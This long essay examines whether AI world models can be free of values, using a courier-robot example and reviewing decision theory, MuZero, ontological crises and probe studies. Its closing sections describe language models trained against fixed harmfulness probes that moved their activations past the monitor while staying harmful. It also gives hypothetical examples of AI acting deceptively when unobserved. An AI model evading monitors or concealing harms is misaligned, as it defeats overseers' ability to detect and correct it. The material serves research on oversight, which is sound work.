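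4. It follows that P(Å | A) = P(Å). Whether the city opens the shortcut is no evidence about whether opening it is good.
5. Ordinary evidence can make that last equation false.

To illustrate the fifth step, suppose the agent starts with a credence of 1/4 in each of the four combinations of A and Å. A reliable observer of city politics then tells it, "If they keep the shortcut closed, they'll be passing up something good." This rules out the case where the shortcut stays closed and opening it would have been bad.

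| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Opens, and that is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Opens, and that is bad | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Stays closed, but opening would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Stays closed, and opening would be bad | 1/4 | 0 |
| P(Å) | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| P(Å given A) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The agent's desire for A should now be 2/3 according to the first step, but 1/2 according to the second and third. To resolve the contradiction, Lewis thought we should reject the thesis, because he wasn't prepared to give up ordinary updating.

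Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, point out that loosening the equation so that desire only roughly matches belief doesn't help, because the gap can be too large. If the observer had said, "They'll open it only if that's a bad idea", P(Å) would be 1/3 and P(Å | A) would be 0.

Interpreting "good" as "what the residents want" doesn't help either. Bradley and Stefánsson note that Å can mean that A is objectively good or that A would satisfy some person's desires. The proof is the same on either reading, as long as the agent is uncertain whether Å is true.

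### Ways round the proof

*Defending desire-as-belief* (Price, 1989) was the earliest reply. The repair usually credited to Price makes the belief conditional, so that V(A) = P(Å | A). The agent's desire for A then equals its probability that A is good if A happens. In the example, this desire stays at 1/2 after the observer's remark, so there is no contradiction.

The conditional version has a consequence that Lewis disliked. If an outcome is described so completely that the description includes every fact about what is good, the agent's desire for it must be exactly 1 or 0, and no evidence can ever change that. The agent can learn only how likely each such outcome is. Lewis didn't think this was what Hume's opponents were looking for. An engineer may not mind, because a permanent rule to do what turns out to be good is roughly what she wants.

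Hájek and Pettit keep the original equation but let the meaning of "good" depend on the agent's state of mind, much as the meaning of "here" depends on where the speaker is. When the agent's credences change, Å becomes a different proposition, and its probability can stay equal to the agent's desire. Lewis had anticipated this and called it too easy, since with enough propositions available, some proposition will always have the required probability. Hájek and Pettit answer that an easy solution is still a solution, and that several established theories of ethics treat "good" this way.

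Their reply is less useful for a courier robot meant to learn what residents want, because those wants don't change when the robot hears a remark about city politics. An auditor also couldn't use a variable whose meaning changed with the robot's beliefs, since Monday's figure wouldn't be comparable with Tuesday's.

*Desire-as-belief revisited* (Bradley and List, 2009) divides each possible world into a factual part and an evaluative part, and shows that the desire-as-belief thesis is consistent if the agent treats the two parts as independent. Learning only facts then never changes the agent's credence about what is good. The observer's remark connects what the city does with what is good, so it isn't a purely factual observation.

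This is a valid answer to Lewis, but it would stop a value learner from learning. If facts and values are independent in the robot's credences, the routes that human couriers take are no evidence about w, however many the robot observes. Value learning depends on exactly the correlations that the construction removes. (A designer could avoid this by classing "what the residents want" as a fact, but she would then need another proposition to serve as Å.)

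Bradley and List also suggest that people who accept such correlations could instead drop Invariance. Their example is a decathlete who is poor at sprinting and good at the high jump. She would like a scoring system that favours jumpers, but if she learned that she would sprint well, she might prefer one that favours sprinters. Her evaluation of a scoring system changes with her beliefs about her performance.

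Bradley and Stefánsson go further and argue that Invariance was never plausible in the decision theory Lewis used. That theory measures desire by how welcome a piece of news would be. The more confident someone is that she will survive the day, the less she gains from hearing that she will, so her desire for it falls towards neutral. But the courier's scores don't measure how welcome news is. At w = 1,000 the fast route scores 4 whether the robot is considering it or already driving along it, so Invariance holds for the courier, and its designers need another way to avoid Lewis's result.

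### What a learned "goodness" variable can still do

The proof rules out a robot that stores the probability that an outcome is good, uses that number as its desire for the outcome, and updates on any evidence it receives. It doesn't show that a robot can't learn about values or use what it learns.

Even without the proof, that design would be poor, because a yes-or-no variable can't represent *how* good something is. Bradley and Stefánsson imagine two friends, Ann and Bob, who have fallen overboard. Saving Ann is almost certainly good, so the probability that it is good is close to 1. Saving both is about twice as desirable, but a probability can't exceed 1. If six friends had fallen in and probability had to be proportional to desirability, the probability that it is good to save any one of them could be no higher than about 1/6. Likewise, the courier can be certain that injuries are bad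 and still not know whether w is 1,000 or 10,000.

Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposed instead that a rational person desires things in proportion to their *expected* goodness. He argued that this view is consistent with decision theory and that both sides of the debate about Hume should accept it. However, *A triviality result for the “Desire by Necessity” thesis* presents a proof that Broome's thesis and three other reasonable conditions can hold together only in trivial cases.

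Dewey's agent already works with expected goodness. It assigns probabilities to whole utility functions, each of which can give an injury any score. It also uses the probabilities it would assign if a given future came about, so it resembles the conditional version credited to Price.

That conditional form needs care when the robot is choosing its own actions. Suppose the courier robot believes that its designers knew the residents' values and built it well. It reasons that a well-built robot would take the fast route 90 per cent of the time if w were 1,000, and 10 per cent of the time if w were 10,000. Given that it takes the fast route, the probability that w is 10,000 is therefore only 10 per cent, and the route scores 3.1. The robot then takes the fast route, although its only evidence that w is low is its own decision to do so.

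Causal decision theory, which rates an action by what it would cause instead of what it would indicate, blocks this reasoning. Taking the fast route doesn't cause residents to care less about injuries, so the robot should keep its expected w at 5,500 and take the slow route. Hájek and Pettit note that Lewis favoured causal decision theory for choosing actions and used evidential decision theory only to measure how desirable a state of affairs is. Graham Oddie argued in 1994 that someone who adopts a suitable form of causal decision theory can consistently accept one form of Lewis's target thesis. A designer can use the causal approach without settling that debate. The robot can be allowed to update w when it sees a human courier take the fast route, but not when it decides to take that route itself.

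## The view that a world model cannot be free of values

A courier robot can have accurate forecasts and a heavy penalty for accidents and still choose badly because of its categories. Suppose its world model records only whether a trip ends in an "incident", which could be anything from a scratched casing to an injured pedestrian. The fast route still saves 5 minutes at a 1 in 1,000 risk of an injury. The slow route runs through a narrow passage where the robot scrapes a wall on 1 trip in 50. If each incident costs c units, then

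EU(fast) = 5 − c/1,000

EU(slow) = −c/50

The fast route scores higher whatever penalty c the designers choose, and raising c widens its lead. If the model had separate categories for injuries and scratches, with penalties of 10,000 and 10, the fast route would score −5 and the slow one −0.2, so the robot would take the slow one. The forecasts are correct with either set of categories. But when injuries and scratches share a category, no value of c can make an injury count as worse than a scratch, because whoever drew up the categories treated them as the same thing.

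People who think no world model can be free of values generalise from cases like this. They hold that values enter an agent before anyone assigns a score, when a person or a training process determines what the model will distinguish.

### Values in the categories

Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that what people care about shows partly in how they divide up the possibilities. The main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. Masha's conscious beliefs and feelings are secular, but when she plans lunch she still asks "meat or dairy?", and she still counts her days from sunset. Asking "spicy or not?" instead would lead to different lunches. Aronowitz concludes that Masha still partly values her old way of life, because it still shapes the options she considers.

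One objection is that categories only reflect values held elsewhere. Aronowitz accepts this for some artificial agents. For example, a designer might build three robots for the same hedge mazes, one to trim the hedges, one to find the way out and one to clear the paths. The first has to represent the height of the hedges, the second needs only a floor plan, and the third has to represent the weight of each obstacle. Someone who saw only these representations could guess which robot had which job. But the designer chose the jobs first and derived the categories from them, so the categories add nothing to what the robots value.

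People's habits of categorizing come from language, upbringing and memory, and people don't recalculate them each time their goals change. In an experiment that Aronowitz cites, French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. The French speakers were more likely to mark a new event when someone changed direction, which matches how French uses its verbs of motion. Aronowitz argues that categories that arise independently of a person's goals in this way are part of what the person values.

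Aronowitz illustrates this with a man called Hamza, who always picks the option that is best for birds but compares only single and double glazing when he buys windows. He knows that the coating on the glass matters more to birds, but he doesn't use this knowledge to plan. The usual account is that he cares fully about birds and has framed the problem badly. Aronowitz instead considers him ambivalent, and holds that he could become consistent by changing either his categories or his stated concern.

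That second option seems wrong for the courier. If its engineers had copied the category "incident" from an insurer's claim form, they would want to fix the category rather than care less about injuries. But the example shows how a robot could end up with an insurer's priorities that its designers never chose.

Aronowitz also says that her argument doesn't apply to ideal agents. In the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, the desirability of a coarse outcome is the average of the finer outcomes it contains, weighted by their probabilities. An "incident" would then count as −10,000 on the fast route and −10 on the slow one, and the robot would choose correctly. But to work out those averages, the robot would need the distinction that its model lacks.

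### Models that need only get the returns right

Some machine learning researchers deliberately let the agent's purpose shape its world model. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that an agent with limited capacity shouldn't use it to predict everything. The model has to be right only where errors would change the returns that the agent calculates when it plans.

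Their definition uses the Bellman update, the basic step of many planning methods:

T_π v(s) = E[r(s, A) + γ v(S′)]

Here π is a policy (a rule for choosing actions), and v is any function that gives each state a number. The update adds the immediate reward r for the policy's action A in state s to γ times the number for the next state S′. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and functions if they produce the same update for every policy and function in the set.

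A value-equivalent model can be badly wrong about the world. Suppose the courier's w is 10,000 and there is no discount. An accurate model gives the fast route 5 − 10 = −5. A model in which the fast route never injures anyone but always ends in a ten-minute traffic jam also gives 5 − 10 = −5, so the two models are value-equivalent. If the city council then lowers w to 1,000, the accurate model gives 4, but the traffic-jam model still gives −5 because the length of its jam reflects the old w.

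Requiring the model to give the right answer for both values of w would rule out the imaginary jam. Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that as the set of policies and functions grows, fewer models qualify, until only the true one is left, if it was among the candidates. This can take many functions. In a world with 100 states and 4 actions, the transition probabilities contain 39,600 free numbers. Matching 10 independent functions, under policies that together try every action in every state, can leave up to 36,000 of those numbers undetermined, and it takes 100 functions to determine them all.

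The paper also compares models trained this way with models trained to make the observed transitions as probable as possible. The experiments used two small grid games and a task of balancing a pole on a cart, with limits on how complex the models could be. The value-equivalent models led to better policies, and their advantage was largest under the tightest limits. The follow-up paper *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) describes the benefit as being able to ignore aspects of the environment that are unrelated to the task. A person or reward signal that determines the task therefore also determines what the model may ignore.

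### What MuZero's model may discard

The best-known model of this kind is in MuZero, a game-playing program that DeepMind introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019). MuZero turns what it observes into a hidden state, a list of numbers with no fixed meaning. A learned function then takes a hidden state and a possible action and returns the next hidden state.

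In training, MuZero takes a stretch of recorded play and rolls its model forward five steps, using the recorded actions. At each step it predicts the reward, the value and the policy. The training process compares these predictions with the reward and return that followed (in video games, the return is partly an estimate) and the moves that MuZero's search recommended. The objective does not require the hidden state to match the real state of the game or to contain enough information to redraw the screen.

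MuZero matched AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program, at Go, chess and shogi, even though only AlphaZero was given the rules. It also set a new record on a standard set of 57 Atari video games.

A courier's world model, trained in the same way to save time and avoid injuries, could safely discard the colour of passing vans. It could also discard the fact that pedestrians often have to jump out of the courier's way, provided that this doesn't help to predict injuries. If the council later added a penalty for frightening people, the model might lack the information needed to predict when the penalty would apply. The training objective allows the model to discard this information but doesn't require it to, so a particular network might keep it.

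He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested how far such models can be trusted beyond the behaviour they learned from. They trained 30 agents on the cart-and-pole task, 30 on a simulated moon landing and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, and compared the returns each model predicted with the true ones. The predictions got worse the more the evaluated policy differed from the one that had collected the data. MuZero works despite this because its search favours actions that its learned policy already recommends, for which the model is more accurate.

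Planning for a new goal with the old model could go wrong even if the model had kept all the relevant facts, because a new goal calls for new behaviour, and He and colleagues found the predictions least reliable for new behaviour.

### Predicting the reward directly

*Predict the Reward, Not the World* presents ForeCritic, a model that predicts reward without forecasting events. Given a task and two programs, ForeCritic gives the probability that each program would score higher. This saves time for agents that write machine-learning programs and keep the best one, because a single run can take hours. The researchers trained ForeCritic on 5,000 pairs of programs, each labelled with the program that had scored higher when both were run.

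On 12,438 new pairs, ForeCritic picked the better program 79.4 per cent of the time, compared with 54.5 per cent before this training. General-purpose language models got between 53 and 62 per cent of the pairs right. On the 501 pairs where both programs were new to it, ForeCritic was right 71.5 per cent of the time. Adding it to three agents cut the average time per task by a factor of 4.4 to 7.5, and average scores either rose or stayed within 0.01 of the originals. The agent results are only a rough guide because they come from one run on each of ten tasks.

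The paper also proves that predicting a program's run before choosing can't beat the best possible direct choice from the same information. This result is modest, since a forecast computed from the code adds no evidence beyond the code itself. The theorem compares ideal decision rules, so it doesn't show which method a real network would learn more easily.

A small example in the paper is more relevant to values. It compares two programs, each of which logs one result that matters, success or failure, followed by ten irrelevant yes-or-no entries. Program 1 succeeds 80 per cent of the time and program 2 succeeds 30 per cent of the time, but 10 per cent of the irrelevant entries are "yes" for program 1 and 90 per cent are for program 2. A very simple model can describe each program only by a single rate. When it is fitted to the whole log, that rate is about 0.16 for program 1 and 0.85 for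 program 2, so choosing the higher rate selects the worse program every time. Fitting the model only to the success-or-failure results leads to the correct choice.

A model too simple to capture everything must get something wrong, and the training objective determines what. Treating every log entry equally is also a choice about what matters, and here it's a bad one. But the example doesn't show that every model must put one task first, because a model with two rates per program could describe both the successes and the log.

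### World knowledge inside a value function

An agent that learns only to predict reward may still pick up facts about the world. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) looks for such facts in an agent that plays Crafter, a simple two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. The agent earns 1 point the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, such as making a tool or finding a diamond. It also gains or loses 0.1 whenever its health rises or falls. It has no separate world model, only a policy and a value function.

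The researchers trained the agent for 10 billion steps, collected 10,000 episodes and edited single features of the recorded situations to see how the predicted value changed. In Crafter, a player needs an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond. The researchers took situations in which the agent was about to collect a diamond and made versions without the diamond, without the pickaxe and without either. If the value function had learned only that diamonds are associated with reward, a diamond would raise the predicted value even without the pickaxe.

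| Expected result | How often it held |
|---|---|
| Diamond with an iron pickaxe has the highest value of the four versions | 95.6% of 3,483 situations |
| Iron with a stone pickaxe has the highest value of the four versions | 87.7% of 6,567 situations |
| A ripe plant has a higher value than an unripe one | 99.3% of 1,883 situations |

If the order were random, the first two results would hold about a quarter of the time and the third about half. The value function therefore contains something like the rule that diamonds require pickaxes, though the evidence comes from one main agent and one training run.

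These facts are hard to separate from the agent's rewards. The value function also predicts less future reward when the agent is carrying more equipment, because a well-equipped agent has usually completed most of its achievements. Swapping early and late inventories showed this pattern in 89 per cent of pairs. The pattern can hide real knowledge. A player needs a wooden pickaxe to collect stone, but the value function typically predicts less reward when an agent near stone has one, because having a pickaxe is a sign that few rewards remain.

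The agent's behaviour also shows how much the rewards leave out. In 69 per cent of episodes it ended the game by walking into lava, which carries no penalty, whereas each loss of health carries a penalty of 0.1. Once most achievements are complete, staying alive mainly exposes the agent to further penalties. This scoring explains the behaviour without appealing to emotion, although Naderi and colleagues describe it as depression. When they trained another agent with a penalty of 2 points for dying, it stopped walking into lava and became better at the two hardest achievements.

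### Recovering the facts from a capable agent

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a theorem that helps the other side of the argument. They consider an agent that can accept many different goals, including chains of up to n subgoals, such as reaching one place and then another. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. The theorem shows that anyone who can observe how this agent responds to different goals can work out the transition probabilities of its environment, with an error of at most

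√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where P is the true probability of the transition.

The method offers the agent a choice between two goals that it can't pursue together. For instance, one could tell the courier to pick either a street where at most 10 of its next 100 trips will be delayed or another street where more than 10 will. Its choice shows which goal is easier to achieve, and varying the numbers narrows down the chance of delay on each street. In a test on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method recovered fairly accurate probabilities even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

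Richens and colleagues set the agent's goals, so only its forecasts are unknown, which avoids the usual ambiguity between forecasts and values. Inverse reinforcement learning instead works out the goal from behaviour and a known world model. An agent that does well at many unrelated goals must hold information about the world that doesn't depend on any one of them. This agrees with Grimm and colleagues' result that a model that has to serve enough functions becomes the true one. A narrow agent needn't learn so much. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing about the world can be recovered this way from an agent that is only good at goals it must achieve in one step.

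The guarantee is weak for rare events, which are often the ones that matter most. Suppose the chance of an injury is 1 in 1,000, and the agent handles chains of 101 subgoals with δ = 0.1. The error can then be as large as 0.47 percentage points, nearly five times the risk. To guarantee an error below half the risk, the agent would need to handle chains of about 8,900 subgoals. Even a very capable courier might therefore know little about how often it hurts people, unless some of its goals depended on that.

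The theorem also takes the list of states as given. If the list contains "incident" but not "injury", the method can recover the probability of an incident but not of an injury. The theorem therefore answers the worry that a model must serve a single goal, but not Aronowitz's point about categories.

### Words that describe and evaluate at once

Some categories in ordinary language seem to be evaluative. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), the philosopher Bernard Williams called words such as "treachery", "brutality" and "courage" thick ethical concepts. Whether they apply depends on the facts, but when they do apply, they usually give people a reason to act. "Good" and "wrong" are thin, because they evaluate an action without describing it in much detail.

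The American philosopher Hilary Putnam used "cruel" as his main example in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002). A historian who writes that a ruler's cruelty provoked a rebellion seems both to explain the rebellion and to condemn the ruler. Putnam rejected the view that the word can be split into a neutral description and a separate attitude of disapproval. The obvious neutral description, "causes great suffering", also fits surgeons before anaesthetics, who weren't usually cruel. Adding "without good reason" would exclude the surgeons, but calling a reason good is itself an evaluation.

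A facts-only predictor may still be able to understand "cruel". Williams himself thought that an insightful observer, such as an anthropologist, could learn to anticipate how a community uses such a word without sharing its values. A forecast that most residents would call an action cruel is an attributed judgement like any other.

Designers face a difficulty when they use the word "cruel" themselves. A safety rule against "cruel treatment" raises the same problem as one against "harm", because someone has to decide whose use of the word counts. Thick words also make the problem easy to miss, because "the guards were cruel" looks much more like an ordinary report than "torture is wrong" does.

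### Rudner's argument and Jeffrey's reply

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that values enter science even when every word is neutral. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. The strength required depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, Rudner argued that we should demand far more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

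The courier faces the same issue at a crossing. Suppose driving straight over saves 5 minutes but injures someone if the crossing isn't clear. The robot should accept "the crossing is clear" only if the chance of being wrong is below 5/w. With w = 1,000 it needs to be 99.5 per cent sure, and with w = 10,000 it needs to be 99.95 per cent sure. A world model that reported only "clear" would have to use a threshold like these, which depends on somebody's view of how bad an injury is.

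Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists can report probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting hypotheses, and leave the decisions to the people who have to act. A batch of vaccine might be safe enough for animals but not for children, so no single verdict of "safe" would suit both uses. If the courier's model outputs a 99.7 per cent chance that the crossing is clear, the robot with w = 1,000 can go while the one with w = 10,000 waits. LawZero's Scientist AI follows the same principle, since its predictor returns probabilities.

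Rudner had already considered this argument and objected that a scientist who reports a probability of 99.7 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that this is the right probability. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of belief isn't the same as accepting a claim about it. He seems right, since a model can output 0.997 without first checking whether "the probability is 0.997" has passed a further threshold.

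A better objection concerns decisions made before the final probability is calculated. Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) discusses pathologists who examined the same rat liver slides from a study of the toxic chemical dioxin and disagreed about which showed tumours. Similar disagreements could affect the courier. Suppose the records of 100,000 trips contain 100 clear injuries and 50 doubtful ones. With w = 4,000, the fast route scores 1 if the person classifying the records leaves out the doubtful cases and −1 if she includes them, so her decision changes the route.

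Someone who agrees with Jeffrey could ask her to give each doubtful case a probability instead. If she gave each one 40 per cent, the fast route would score 0.2. This helps, but probabilities can't replace every decision. Somebody still has to decide which events to record, when a sensor is too faulty to use and when to stop checking.

Training raises a similar problem, because a finite model can't be equally accurate about everything. The standard training objective penalises a model more heavily the lower the probability it gave to what happened. Suppose one model gives rain a 55 per cent chance when the true figure is 50 per cent, and another gives injuries a 1 in 10,000 chance when the true figure is 1 in 1,000. On average, the objective penalises the error about rain about 3.6 times as heavily. But for a courier with w = 10,000, the error about injuries changes the fast route's score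 from −5 to 4, so the courier chooses the wrong route. Weighting injuries more heavily in training would reflect a judgement about their importance, and so would leaving the weights equal, even if nobody had thought about it.

Jeffrey's reply therefore means that a facts-only predictor doesn't need a threshold for when a risk is small enough to ignore, but its designers still have to decide what to measure and where accuracy matters most.

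A defender of the facts-only view can accept this and still keep the claim that matters most for safety. Splitting "incident" into injuries and scratches changes what the predictor forecasts, but accident records can still show that its forecasts are wrong. And forecasting injuries carefully doesn't make a predictor prefer fewer of them. Its auditors would need to see more than w, though, because if they saw only a penalty of 10,000, they wouldn't know that the same penalty applied to a scratch.

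## Can a score stay attached to the right thing when the model changes?

When engineers split "incident" into injuries and scratches, the courier robot's forecasts become more useful, but its old penalty for incidents no longer matches any category. Engineers who make the split by hand can choose new penalties at the same time. A robot that learns its own world model might make such a split without reporting it, and would then need a rule for applying its old scores to the new categories.

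*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this situation an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of states and objects that a model recognises. Its example is an agent that has learned classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by how the region's atoms move. If a quantum model replaces the classical one, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the goal may not correspond to any of the new states.

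The agent could avoid the crisis by scoring only its sensor readings, because the list of possible readings stays the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory. People care about what happens in the world, and a reading is only a proxy that the agent may manipulate. Active inference agents with preferences over observations avoid the crisis in the same way and have the same weakness.

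### De Blanc's method

De Blanc works with models that have a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new hidden state, and that state produces a sensor reading. The old and new models have the same actions and readings but different states.

The method looks for a map φ that gives, for each new state s, a probability distribution over the old states t that it resembles. The utility of a new state is then an average of old utilities:

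U_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) × U_old(t)

To find φ, the method also looks for a second map, from old states to new ones. With a good pair of maps, each model can simulate the other. If we translate a new state into the old model, predict an action's effect there, and translate the result back, we should get close to what the new model predicts directly. The sensor readings should also agree, and both tests should work in the other direction too. A computer search adjusts the two maps to make the total mismatch as small as it can, without using the names of the states.

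De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. The agent can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The table shows the best map from ten runs of the search. It also shows the scores that map gives for de Blanc's goal and, for comparison, for the goal of standing on the old square 3.

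| New square | Old square it resembles | Score if the goal was old square 4 | Score if the goal was old square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (50.3%) or 3 (49.6%) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The method gives the obvious answer for de Blanc's goal. The other goal is harder, because the old square 3 was both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. In the longer corridor, those descriptions fit different squares, and neither model contains information about which one the designers meant. The map gives square 4 the full score and square 3 about half, so an agent whose designers meant "two steps from the left" would stand in the wrong place.

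The search also found several local optima, and a different pair of maps could produce different scores. De Blanc reports that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is roughly true of the old squares, which come back as themselves at least 85 per cent of the time, but the new middle square does so only 28 per cent of the time. He calls the method ad hoc and says it isn't computationally practical for large models.

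### One state becomes two

Suppose the courier robot's old model has a single state called "delivered", worth 30 units, where one unit is a minute saved. When the designers chose that number, someone answered the door on nine trips out of ten. The robot then learns to distinguish a parcel handed to a person from one left on the doorstep. In the old model, both new states resemble only "delivered", so de Blanc's map sends both to it and each gets a score of 30.

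Now nobody answers the door, and the robot can leave the parcel or wait 5 minutes for the recipient. The table compares the copied scores with two alternatives that give the same average over past deliveries.

| Score for handing over | Score for doorstep | Average over past deliveries | Waiting 5 minutes | Leaving the parcel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 25 | 30 |
| 32 | 12 | 30 | 27 | 12 |
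| 29 | 39 | 30 | 24 | 39 |

The second row suits residents who worry about theft, and the third suits residents who dislike being disturbed. The old score of 30 fits all three rows equally well, so it can't determine whether the robot should wait. Copying it is itself a judgement that the new distinction doesn't matter.

The translation works perfectly here. The robot can still tell whether a parcel counts as "delivered" in the old sense, much as an engineer who knows about molecules can still read a thermometer. But it lacks a preference that nobody had reason to state before.

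### The pointers problem

A similar mismatch can exist before the model changes. *Values* points out that two agents in the same world will typically have different world models. John Wentworth discussed the case of a person and a robot in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). People care about trees, cars and other people's happiness, which they infer rather than observe directly. Their values therefore take latent variables in their own models as inputs, and those variables may correspond to nothing in the robot's model.

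Wentworth's example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. Suppose a resident asks the courier robot to avoid a graveyard because crossing it disturbs the ghosts. The robot has no ghosts in its model, so it could drop the request as meaningless. But the resident might, on reflection, want people to show respect for the dead. The robot could instead aim to keep the resident *believing* that the ghosts are undisturbed, but then it could cross whenever the resident wasn't looking.

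Wentworth illustrates the second mistake, which doesn't depend on ghosts, with an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks pictures of mass graves low but doesn't notice killings that the pictures leave out, so the AI learns to prefer killings that stay out of the news. Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead doesn't solve this, because they can't foresee all the effects, their own models may be wrong, and some actions may not fit their models.

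The AI may predict badly if it uses the person's model, but the things the person cares about may be undefined in the AI's own model.

Some concepts do carry over. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when one agent can be sure that its latent variable is a function of another agent's. They assume that both agents make the same predictions about some set of observations, and that each agent's latent variables fully explain the connections between those observations. The guarantee then holds exactly when the first agent's variable meets two conditions:

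- Mediation: once the variable is known, one observation gives no further information about another.
- Redundancy: each observation is enough on its own to determine the variable.

Their standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. The temperature can be measured from any sizeable portion of the gas, and once it is known, the details of one portion don't help predict those of another. For the courier, "injury" would qualify if hospital records and police records each showed reliably whether someone was hurt, and were otherwise unrelated. Any other model that explained why the two sets of records agree would then contain enough information to tell whether someone was hurt.

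Real records miss some injuries, but the theorem allows for small errors. A larger limitation is that such variables don't always exist, and the proof doesn't show where to find one inside a neural network. The theorem also guarantees only that the concept carries over, so "delivered" might meet both conditions while the doorstep still has no score.

### How each view would carry the score over

On the fixed-scoring view, Hibbard would have the agent match the designer's description of what matters to structures in its learned model. A description can contain more information than one number attached to one state. The words "parcel at the right address" fit both new kinds of delivery, to a person and to a doorstep, but photographs of people accepting parcels fit only the first. The photographs would determine which kind counts, though perhaps only because the photographer preferred to photograph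 people, and not because the designer cared about the difference.

Hibbard has the agent spend an initial period learning its model before the final utility function takes over. This avoids matching descriptions to a very crude model. But he expects agents in many real settings to keep learning afterwards, so they would have to repeat the matching.

Bengio and colleagues state the harmful event H in ordinary language, so the wording can stay the same when a new Predictor replaces the old one, but the new Predictor may interpret it differently. In the earlier example, the Predictor gave weights of 60, 30 and 10 per cent to three readings of "harm", and the combined risk was about 5.6 per cent. If a retrained Predictor gave them weights of 80, 15 and 5 per cent, the combined risk of the same action would fall to about 2.8 per cent. Using several readings prevents one mistaken reading from determining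 the whole risk estimate, but designers would still need to check the weights after each retraining.

A value-learning robot can treat the three rows of the delivery table as competing hypotheses. If it thinks they are equally likely, leaving the parcel scores 27 on average and waiting scores about 25.3, so it leaves the parcel. A reliable answer about which row is right would raise its average to 32, a gain of 5 minutes, so the robot has a reason to ask just when its model has changed. This approach seems the best response to a split, but it works only if the robot's candidate scores include some that treat the two kinds of delivery differently.

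People who think no world model is free of values would say that the split itself raised the question of whether the new distinction matters. They would also say that no translation rule could be neutral, because any rule has to treat the distinction as important or unimportant.

### Does a readout survive retraining?

Researchers can partly test these ideas in language models. They can train a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, and then check whether it still works after the model changes.

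*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trained probes on four base models to separate unsafe requests from safe ones. The 450 training prompts included safe requests with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. Tsatsos then applied each probe, unchanged, to two successors of its base model: a reasoning model trained on text written by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1, and the developer's chat model. The table gives the AUC, which is the chance that the probe scores a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one.

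| Base model | AUC on the base model | Change on the reasoning model | Change on the chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | −0.006 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | +0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | +0.027 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | +0.006 |

The probes worked about as well as before, even though the direction that separates unsafe prompts from safe ones had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees during retraining. This may be partly because a probe reads activations along only one direction, so movement at right angles to that direction doesn't change its score.

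In a second set of prompts, the probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of benign requests that sounded harmful when applied to the base models. The same probes flagged 38 to 68 per cent when applied to the reasoning models. This suggests that a score can survive retraining and still partly track the wrong thing, in this case whether a request sounds harmful rather than whether it is.

These successors also kept their base model's architecture and much of its internal representation, so the test was much milder than an ontological crisis. Tsatsos cites earlier work on models with hidden triggers, in which a similar readout transferred between models with the same base but not between models with different bases.

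How well a probe transfers to a retrained model also depends on where it reads the network. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested probes for the authorship of a text, which is not an evaluative concept. The probes transferred between base and retrained models with little loss when they read activations at the text itself. When they read activations at the point where the model forms its answer, they transferred only partly, and hardly at all for one model and set of texts. If the same holds for harm, a probe reading at the text could still detect that a model represents harm after retraining has changed how the model uses that information.

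### Does it survive optimization?

A planner or training process that optimizes for the probe's score will find the probe's errors much faster than ordinary retraining, which doesn't optimize for that score.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested this on two language models that comply with harmful requests. The researchers fitted probes on 750 harmful and 750 benign responses. At each training step, the model wrote responses, the probes scored its activations, and the researchers adjusted the model to move those activations to the benign side. A second term in the objective limited changes to the model's ordinary behaviour.

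When the probes were kept fixed, the penalty fell to zero, but a standard measure of harmful compliance stayed above 0.40 in every model. The training had moved the activations across the probes' boundary without removing the harmful behaviour. Byrnes worried about this failure when he imagined a frozen network inside LeCun's cost module.

Refitting the probes to the model's current activations after each step gave much better results. Harmful compliance fell substantially. In a separate experiment on honesty, the share of honest answers under pressure rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. New probes trained from scratch on the final models detected harmfulness and dishonesty almost as well as on the original models.

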